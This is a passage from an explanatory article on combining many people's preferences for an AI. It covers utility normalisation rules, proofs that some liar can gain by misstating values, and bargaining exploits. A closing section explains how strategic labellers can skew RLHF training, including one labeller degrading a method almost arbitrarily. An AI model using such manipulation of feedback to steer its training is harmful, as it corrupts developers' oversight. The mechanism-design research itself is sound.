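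One respondent suggested setting a separate scale for each possible size of the universe. The total utilitarian would then have one point at stake in either case, but a happy life would count a thousand times less in the large universe than in the small one. The respondent acknowledged that separate scales change the expected values, and asked whether there was an obvious improvement.

### The search for a better rule

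Armstrong described his work with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. The post concerns one person who is unsure which moral theory is correct, but the same scaling problem arises when many people want different things. Suppose someone is 99% confident that average wellbeing matters and 1% confident that total wellbeing does. They can create one person with wellbeing 10 or a thousand people with wellbeing 1 each. The average view scores these options 10 and 1, and the total view scores them 10 and 1,000. If the scores are weighted by confidence without rescaling, the thousand people win by 10.99 to 10, even though the chooser is almost certain that creating them is the worse choice.

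The post compares five rules. In this table, "best", "worst" and "average" refer to a person's expected utility across all the plans the AI could follow.

| Rule | What it makes equal for everyone | Treats opposite preferences alike | Ignores duplicate plans | Ignores irrelevant information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | Best minus worst | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-max | Best minus average | No | No | Yes |
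| Min-mean | Average minus worst | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the average | Yes | No | No |
| Mean difference | Average gap between two random plans | Yes | No | No |

Max-min is the only rule that passes all three tests. All five rules fail another test, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that an option nobody chooses not affect the choice among the others. Bob's whip is an example of this failure. Armstrong notes that every Pareto-optimal method of this kind fails this test unless it lets one utility function decide everything.

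Under mean-max, listing a plan twice can change the result. Suppose Alice wants plan A, Bob wants plan B, and each scores their favourite 1 and the other plan 0. Both have a best score of 1 and an average of 0.5, so they have equal weight. Listing plan A twice raises Alice's average to 2/3 and lowers Bob's to 1/3, so the gap between best and average is 1/3 for her and 2/3 for him. The AI divides each person's scores by their gap, which gives Alice twice Bob's weight, and plan A wins.

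Using variance to set the scale fails the test about irrelevant information. Suppose the AI will notice whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue, with equal probability, before it acts. Nobody cares about the colour, but a plan can now specify one action for red and another for blue. A random plan's score is then the average of two random actions' scores, which tends to fall closer to the middle, so the variance halves. The best, worst and average scores don't change. If the star is visible only in situations that matter to Bob, only his variance shrinks, and he gains influence. Armstrong called this failure "a big worry", because the AI could never safely leave such details out.

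Despite these results, Armstrong preferred mean-max. He thought that an agent's job is to move the world from a random outcome to the best one, and saw no clear reason why the worst outcome for a person should affect their influence. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), he interpreted max-min as how much utility you would give up to take control from an enemy who wants the opposite of what you want, and mean-max as how much you would give up to take control from someone choosing at random. Mean difference also has an interpretation of this kind, but variance doesn't.

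A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed setting the value of one dollar to 1 in every theory, so that remote possibilities such as Bob's whipping would not matter. Someone replied that a dollar's value reflects only a person's present circumstances. The commenter then noticed a more serious fault. If an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less money, the AI must shrink all of those people's preferences to bring the dollar's value down to 1. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a person with $100,000 gets a hundred times the weight of a person with $1,000.

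### Replacing the random plan

By September 2019 Armstrong had found faults in mean-max, his favourite method. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* he observed that it doesn't define "random" clearly. If the AI chooses by typing the name of an option, random typing will produce a short name more often than a long one. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another to none, it isn't clear whether to count twenty-one options or two. A random plan may also include things that no one would want.

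He suggested using a random dictator instead, which means picking one person by lottery and doing whatever that person wants. The AI would divide each person's utility by the difference between their best case and their expected result from the lottery. Duplicate options no longer matter, and the lottery never selects an outcome that everyone rejects.

The method can still find a compromise. Suppose n people each score their own favourite 1, a shared second choice 0.5, and everything else 0. The lottery would never pick the shared option, but the AI uses the lottery only to set the scale. When it adds the rescaled scores, the shared option's total is n/2 times that of any favourite, so it wins if there are more than two people.

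Armstrong also saw that the method favours majorities twice. Suppose nine people out of ten want one outcome and the tenth wants another, and each scores their favourite 1 and the alternative 0. The nine already have a 90% chance of getting their way in the lottery, so the AI divides their utilities by 0.1, but it divides the tenth person's by 0.9. Each member of the majority therefore counts nine times as much as the dissenter, and together they count 81 times as much. Armstrong wasn't sure how serious this was, and the obvious corrections he considered had problems too. It seems serious for CEV, because people would lose influence merely for being unusual.

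### The case for variance

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer variance because of their "principle of equal say", that theories in which a person has equal confidence should have equal influence. This principle rules out mean-max, which can give opposite preferences different weights. Suppose Alice scores four options 1, 1, 1 and 0, and Bob scores them 0, 0, 0 and 1. Alice's best option is 0.25 above her average, and Bob's is 0.75 above his. Mean-max scales these gaps to be equal, so it gives Alice three times Bob's weight, although they disagree equally strongly about every option.

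In their example against max-min, Sophie has 1% confidence in a moral theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Max-min treats a lie under the absolute theory as being as bad as condemning ten billion people to agony under the utilitarian one, so she must not lie, even if her confidence in the absolute theory is only 0.000001%.

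The same thing would happen in a population of ninety-nine utilitarians and one absolutist. Like Bob, the utilitarians lose influence because they can imagine extremes that have nothing to do with the decision. Scaling by variance reduces this effect. Nearly all the options have similar utilities for the utilitarians, so their variance is small and the AI scales their utilities up. For the absolutist, the options fall into two groups with very different utilities, so the variance is large.

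The formal argument starts from a person who is indifferent between all options and so has no influence on the result. The further someone's scores are from indifference, the more influence they have, so equal say means putting everyone at the same distance from it. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is the same as giving everyone equal variance. But MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord admit that other notions of distance are possible, and one of them gives max-min. A second argument, based on voting power, supports variance if influence includes how much a person gains from swinging the decision, and mean difference if it includes only the chance of swinging it. They conclude "tentatively" that variance is best, because it is the only rule that both arguments can support.

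Calculating the variance also requires a measure, a set of weights saying how much each possible option counts. These weights can greatly change how Alice and Bob split the cookies. Suppose every division of the ten cookies is equally likely, and W is √10 as before. If options with a whipping make up 1% of the total, the variance rule gives Alice 5.4 cookies and Bob 4.6, which is much fairer than the 8 and 2 of max-min. If they make up half, Alice gets 8.5 and Bob 1.5, which is less fair than max-min.

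For the measure, the three authors propose a person's fundamental prior, the probabilities they would assign before seeing any evidence. If the measure used their current beliefs, the scale would shift whenever they learned something. Different people may have different priors, but a rule for combining their preferences needs one prior for everybody. The authors reply that any method of combining preferences already needs shared probabilities. That is a fair defence of variance against its rivals, but it doesn't tell the programmers of a CEV which prior to use.

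As a commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out, an AI can estimate variance from a sample of plans, which is a practical advantage because listing every possible plan is often impossible.

### Settling for a rough scale

Armstrong wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because no rule was clearly better than the others in every way. In a later forum comment, he repeated that he and his colleagues had tried to build a whole theory and found no nice answer. One commenter on the post suggested postponing the problem by giving each theory an equal share of resources now and leaving most of the negotiation to people who understand it better. This would work for money or galaxies, but not for a single set of laws that everyone must live under.

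In another discussion, a critic argued that combining values was intractable. Armstrong replied that it was much more feasible in practice than in theory. The AI could, he said, put everyone's utilities on some scale that was not too unreasonable, add them up and maximise the total. This is sensible when the same option wins on every reasonable scale, as preventing a famine that nobody wants probably would. But no single division of the cookies wins in this way, because Bob's share ranges from 1.5 to 5 depending on the rule and the measure.

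## Incentives to misstate one's values

Bob ended up with two of the ten cookies because he hates being whipped, so he has a reason to hide how much he hates it. If he convinces the AI that he wouldn't mind, his worst case rises to the level of having no cookies, and max-min normalisation gives him five. The first commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post raised this problem, arguing that people who expect the AI to rescale their utilities gain by flattening the ends of their utility function, because the AI then stretches the part in the middle that affects what they get.

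Other lies leave the ends alone. Suppose Eva and Finn face four outcomes:

| Outcome | Eva's utility | Finn's utility | Honest total | Total if Eva claims B is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both are honest, the AI chooses the compromise, B. If Eva understates how much she values B, the AI chooses A, and she gets 1 instead of 0.6 while Finn drops to 0.1. Her highest and lowest reported scores are still 1 and 0, so max-min normalization doesn't correct the lie.

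Finn can defend himself by claiming that A is worth 0 to him and B 0.9, which makes B win again with 1.1. But if he claims that B is worth 0 too, A and C tie at 1. A coin toss between them is worth 0.5 to Eva and 0.55 to Finn, so both do worse than if they had told the truth.

In a sum over eight billion people, Eva's lie would rarely change the outcome, because it shifts the gap between A and B by less than one point. A large group with the same interests could still change it if its members all lied in the same way.

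### Why some liar must gain

Armstrong replied that no rule could be both Pareto-optimal and safe from such strategies, and soon posted a short proof. In it, two people, here called Xenia and Yusuf, state their utilities, and a rule turns these into an outcome or a lottery over outcomes. He assumed that the result is Pareto-optimal and that the two people get equal utility if the stated problem is perfectly symmetric between them.

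The proof uses two situations that look identical once somebody has lied. In this table, each pair gives Xenia's utility and then Yusuf's.

| Stated utilities | True utilities when Yusuf lies | True utilities when Xenia lies |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0.95, 0.4) | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) |

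In Yusuf's situation, if both people were honest, each would get 0.95, which is the only symmetric and Pareto-optimal result. Yusuf instead claims that this outcome is worth only 0.4 to him. In Xenia's situation, each would get 0.55 if both were honest. Xenia instead claims that an outcome worth 0.4 to her is worth 0.6, and that one worth 0.6 is worth 0.95. Each liar misstates only their own utilities, and the rule receives the same numbers in both situations, so it must produce the same result.

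That answer must be Pareto-optimal for the stated numbers, which leaves two possibilities:

- The rule gives (0, 1) some chance of happening and (0.95, 0.4) the remaining chance, if any. Yusuf's lie then pays, because these outcomes are really worth 1 and 0.95 to him, and the average is above 0.95.
- The rule chooses (0.95, 0.4), or (1, 0), or a lottery between them. Xenia's lie then pays, because these outcomes are really worth 0.6 and 1 to her, and honesty would have given her 0.55.

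One commenter doubted this, expecting a fair rule to choose (0.6, 0.6) and leave Yusuf worse off. Armstrong answered that a lottery can give both people slightly more. With a chance of 11/31 for (0, 1) and 20/31 for (0.95, 0.4), each person's stated expected utility is 19/31, or about 0.61. Yusuf's true expected utility is

11/31 × 1 + 20/31 × 0.95 = 30/31 ≈ 0.97,

which is more than the 0.95 he would have got by being honest. Xenia falls from 0.95 to 0.61, so his gain of 0.02 costs her 0.34.

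Armstrong's 2011 rule, which adds up max-min scores, fails in Xenia's situation instead. It picks (0.95, 0.4) because that has the highest stated total, 1.35. Xenia gets 0.6 rather than 0.55, and Yusuf gets 0.4 rather than 0.55.

The proof shows that someone can gain by lying in at least one situation, but not how often such situations arise or how much a liar usually gains.

### Deciding by lottery

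Armstrong removes the incentive to lie by giving up Pareto optimality. Xenia and Yusuf could flip a coin and let the winner decide everything. Neither would gain by lying, because a false statement could only lead to a worse choice for the winner. Economists call this random dictatorship, and it works for any number of people as long as their chances of winning don't depend on what they say.

The loss of utility can be large. In Yusuf's situation, the coin flip gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, although an available outcome would give both of them 0.95. The lottery also gives no weight to shared second choices. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives an example in which 1,000 voters have different favourites but all rank the same option second, and the lottery never selects that option.

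One commenter called Armstrong's proof a special case of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which is about a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them. According to the theorem, no trading procedure can always give the item to whoever values it more, keep both sides honest and leave neither with an expected loss without an outside subsidy. Armstrong's proof isn't a special case of this theorem, because it involves no money, no right to walk away and no beliefs about the other person's values.

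The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is closer. It covers elections in which voters rank the options and the rule picks a winner without using chance. If at least three options can win, either one voter is a dictator or somebody can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. Two voters are enough, although the commenter who mentioned the theorem said that it applies to three or more agents. Armstrong's setting also differs, because his rule uses the strength of preferences and may choose lotteries.

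A theorem by Aanund Hylland covers exactly that setting. Hylland never published it, but Dutta and his co-authors give a simpler proof, using the same max-min scale as Armstrong. They show that with at least three options, random dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule that satisfies unanimity. Unanimity requires only that an option be certain to win if it is everyone's favourite, a much weaker condition than Pareto optimality. Armstrong's result therefore follows from Hylland's.

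The start of the proof shows why the rule disfavours compromises. Suppose Alice's favourite is J, while Bob scores K at 1, J at 0.99 and everything else at 0.5 or less. Bob can make J certain by pretending that it is his favourite too. To keep him honest, the rule must give him an expected score of at least 0.99 when he tells the truth, so the options other than J and K can have a combined chance of at most 2%. This limit shrinks as Bob's scores for J and K get closer. The remaining steps extend the conclusion to people whose preferences aren't nearly tied.

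Nobody notices infinitely small differences in value, so one possible way out is to require that any two options a person values differently differ by at least some fixed amount. Dutta and colleagues found that other strategy-proof rules exist under this requirement, but as they reduced the amount towards zero, the rules approached random dictatorship wherever they converged.

Armstrong's 2019 method, which uses the lottery only to set each person's scale, gives up the lottery's protection against lying.

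### Lying to an honest partner

Armstrong returned to the problem in 2013 with a stronger result about bargaining. Suppose two people agree on a rule for dividing the gains from a deal. If one is honest and the other is a liar who knows the honest person's utilities, the liar can obtain any outcome that the rule would have selected for the honest person and some possible partner, by pretending to have that partner's utilities.

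Many bargaining rules have a default point, which is what happens if there is no agreement, and neither side can be made to accept less. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, showed that this guarantee does little to protect the honest person, even when the default comes from outside and neither person can change it.

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of two people's gains over the default. Suppose the default gives Alice and Bob 0 each, an even deal gives them 0.7 each, and a greedy deal gives Alice 0.1 and Bob 1. If both are honest, the rule selects the even deal, because its product is 0.49 and the greedy deal's is 0.10. Bob then claims that the even deal would leave him at −6. The rule can no longer select that deal, and mixing even a small chance of it with the greedy deal would reduce the product, so the rule selects the greedy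 deal. Alice gets slightly more than the default and may think she bargained well.

If both people lie in this way, they usually end up with the default, which can be worse for both than almost any deal. Armstrong left open whether small lies do only small damage, whether lying to a stranger still benefits the liar, and whether repeated lies and counter-lies would eventually stabilize.

The result assumes that the liar knows everything about the honest partner's preferences. It also depends on which outcomes the rule can select. Random dictatorship lets a liar choose among outcomes too, but only those that follow from winning the lottery, and the liar would already get the best of those by telling the truth.

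Armstrong listed four remedies. People can use rules that are hard to exploit and accept smaller gains from trade. They can work out the other side's true preferences from its code, history or reactions, and refuse to deal with anyone who is too hard to read. They can hide their own preferences. Or they can bargain in large groups, where one false set of preferences is unlikely to exploit everyone. A commenter noted that people already do most of this, and that a shop with fixed prices uses the first remedy, since it ignores what each customer is willing to pay.

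### If the AI reads minds

An AI capable of carrying out CEV might not need to rely on what people say they value. Armstrong's model predicts what people would choose, so Eva couldn't fool it by lying on a form. But if she would lie when asked about B because she knows how the AI will use her answer, then a perfect prediction of her answer reproduces the lie. The AI has to look at what she values, or predict what she would choose if she thought nothing else depended on her choice.

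Even then, Eva could change what she values. The original objection was about modifying one's utility function, not just misreporting it. If Eva trains herself to despise B, the AI will correctly find that she despises it and choose A, which is what she wanted before the training. Parents could also change their children's values. One participant asked whether children should benefit if a parent altered their values genetically in the womb.

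One proposed remedy was for the AI to examine the causal origin of people's values and discount any they acquired in order to influence it. The proposer said the AI should look back as far as necessary to understand how a person's present values depend on the expected benefit of having the AI read them. This is clear enough when Eva trains herself for a month before the AI examines her, but much harder when a political movement teaches its members to refuse all compromise, partly from conviction and partly because refusing works. The AI would have to separate the two motives, perhaps over several generations.

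Another suggestion is for the AI to work out what people would have valued if they had all believed it would use a lie-proof rule such as random dictatorship. It would then apply a Pareto-optimal rule to those values, without having to trace each motive. Eva would gain nothing by training herself to despise B, because she would have had no reason to do so in the imagined history.

This is a clever answer to self-modification, but random dictatorship removes only the incentive to misstate one's own values. People who believed in the lottery would still gain by converting their neighbours or having many children who agreed with them, because each new supporter would raise the chance that their values were chosen. The AI also needs a date at which the imagined history begins. Starting last year would leave older manipulation in place, while starting centuries ago would mean that many people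 now alive were never born.

### Simulated bargaining

Another commenter suggested replacing the sum with a simulated negotiation between everyone, but warned that this would favour the rich and powerful. For example, suppose two people can share 100 units of wealth if they agree, and each unit is worth the same to both. Without a deal, the richer person keeps 60 and the poorer one 10. Under the Nash bargaining solution, they split the remaining 30 equally and end up with 75 and 25. If neither had anything without a deal, each would get 50.

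Someone defended this advantage by arguing that rich people have delayed consumption and let others use their capital. The first commenter replied that people can also inherit money, win it in a lottery or steal it, and that it brings the same bargaining power however they got it. Another participant added that the poor have to delay gratification more often than the rich, so a rule that rewarded patience should favour the poor.

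The programmers could start the simulation from equal shares, but they would then be deciding in advance how much wealth should count. The simulation also has to use true preferences, because a simulated Bob who misstates his values can exploit a simulated Alice just as the real Bob could exploit the real Alice.

### Does variance normalisation resist exaggeration?

Supporters of variance normalisation sometimes argue that it discourages people from exaggerating. The argument works best when people know nothing about one another. Suppose Eva thinks that each extra point she gives an outcome raises its chance of winning by the same small amount, at the expense of the others equally. If r is her reported score for an outcome and u its true utility, her expected gain is proportional to

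Σ (r − average r) × (u − average u).

Under max-min, she does best to score every outcome she likes more than average at 1 and the rest at 0. Her true utilities are 1, 0.6, 0 and 0, so she reports 1, 1, 0 and 0. *Preference intensity representation* supports this for large elections. It proves that two voting rules that add up scores are strategically equivalent there if they share the same extremal ballots, meaning ballots that voters could not reproduce by mixing others. Scoring each option from 0 to 1 has the same extremal ballots as approving or disapproving each option, so strategic voters would gain nothing from being able to express finer shades of preference. The equivalence fails in small electorates.

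Variance normalisation changes Eva's best strategy. Her extreme report has a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.18 for her honest one, so the AI scales it down. When every report has the same variance, the sum above is largest if her report has the same shape as her true utilities, so she does best by reporting honestly.

But this depends on Eva not knowing Finn's preferences. If she knows them, she can use her original lie and claim that B is worth 0.2. Suppose the AI weights the four outcomes equally and divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, as *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* would recommend. The lie lowers Eva's variance from 0.18 to 0.17, so the AI scales her utilities up slightly. B wins by 2.91 to 2.61 if she is honest, but A wins by 2.67 to 1.98 if she lies. Real people are somewhere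 between these cases, since they know roughly what others want and disagree about which outcomes are likely.

### Strategic feedback to language models

Developers of language models already combine many people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labellers compare pairs of answers, and the developers train the model to produce the kind labellers prefer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that the standard method implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. Labellers therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences. For example, if each tie counts for half a point, A and B get 4 points each on Eva's and Finn's honest rankings. If Eva claims to prefer the worthless D to B, and B to C, then A wins by 4 to 3.

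Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that a single strategic labeller can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly in the worst case. In their example, the labeller pretends to care strongly about a feature of the answers that doesn't matter to anyone. They also proved that, without further assumptions, no strategy-proof method with k labellers can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average welfare.

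Their remedy is to estimate how much each labeller cares about each feature and use the median, while allowing for errors in the estimates. If three labellers give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 9, and the last labeller instead claims 900, the median stays at 2 while the average rises from 4 to 301. Under certain conditions, including that the model can vary the relevant features independently, labellers gain little by lying, and the method approaches the best result as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise recommends rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda, and richer questions that reveal how labellers differ.

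Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found that ordinary RLHF can come close to random dictatorship. Suppose labellers always choose the answer they prefer, and each supplies the same share of the labels on every question. The trained model then has the same average effect as picking a labeller at random for each question and following that person's choice. Labellers can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer an answer, because each comparison records only which one they chose. The result about a single strategic labeller is compatible with this because it concerns a method that searches for the behaviour with the highest estimated total, while the model here answers at random, roughly in proportion to the votes.

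Wojtowicz and colleagues found strategy-proof rules besides the lottery, such as a separate majority vote on each question. Hylland's theorem doesn't rule these out because Wojtowicz and colleagues assume a narrower range of preferences, in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features and adds up across questions. This assumption may be reasonable for many requests to a chatbot, but it is less plausible for the future of humanity, where the value of one law or institution often depends on the others.

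The lottery can lose an unlimited amount of welfare when a large majority mildly prefers something that would be terrible for a few people. The loss was limited in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, but both the lottery and a plain sum of utilities left some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data worse off than a model that chose at random would have. The programmers can prevent this by setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone. But the AI must then give extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum, so people could gain by overstating their losses.
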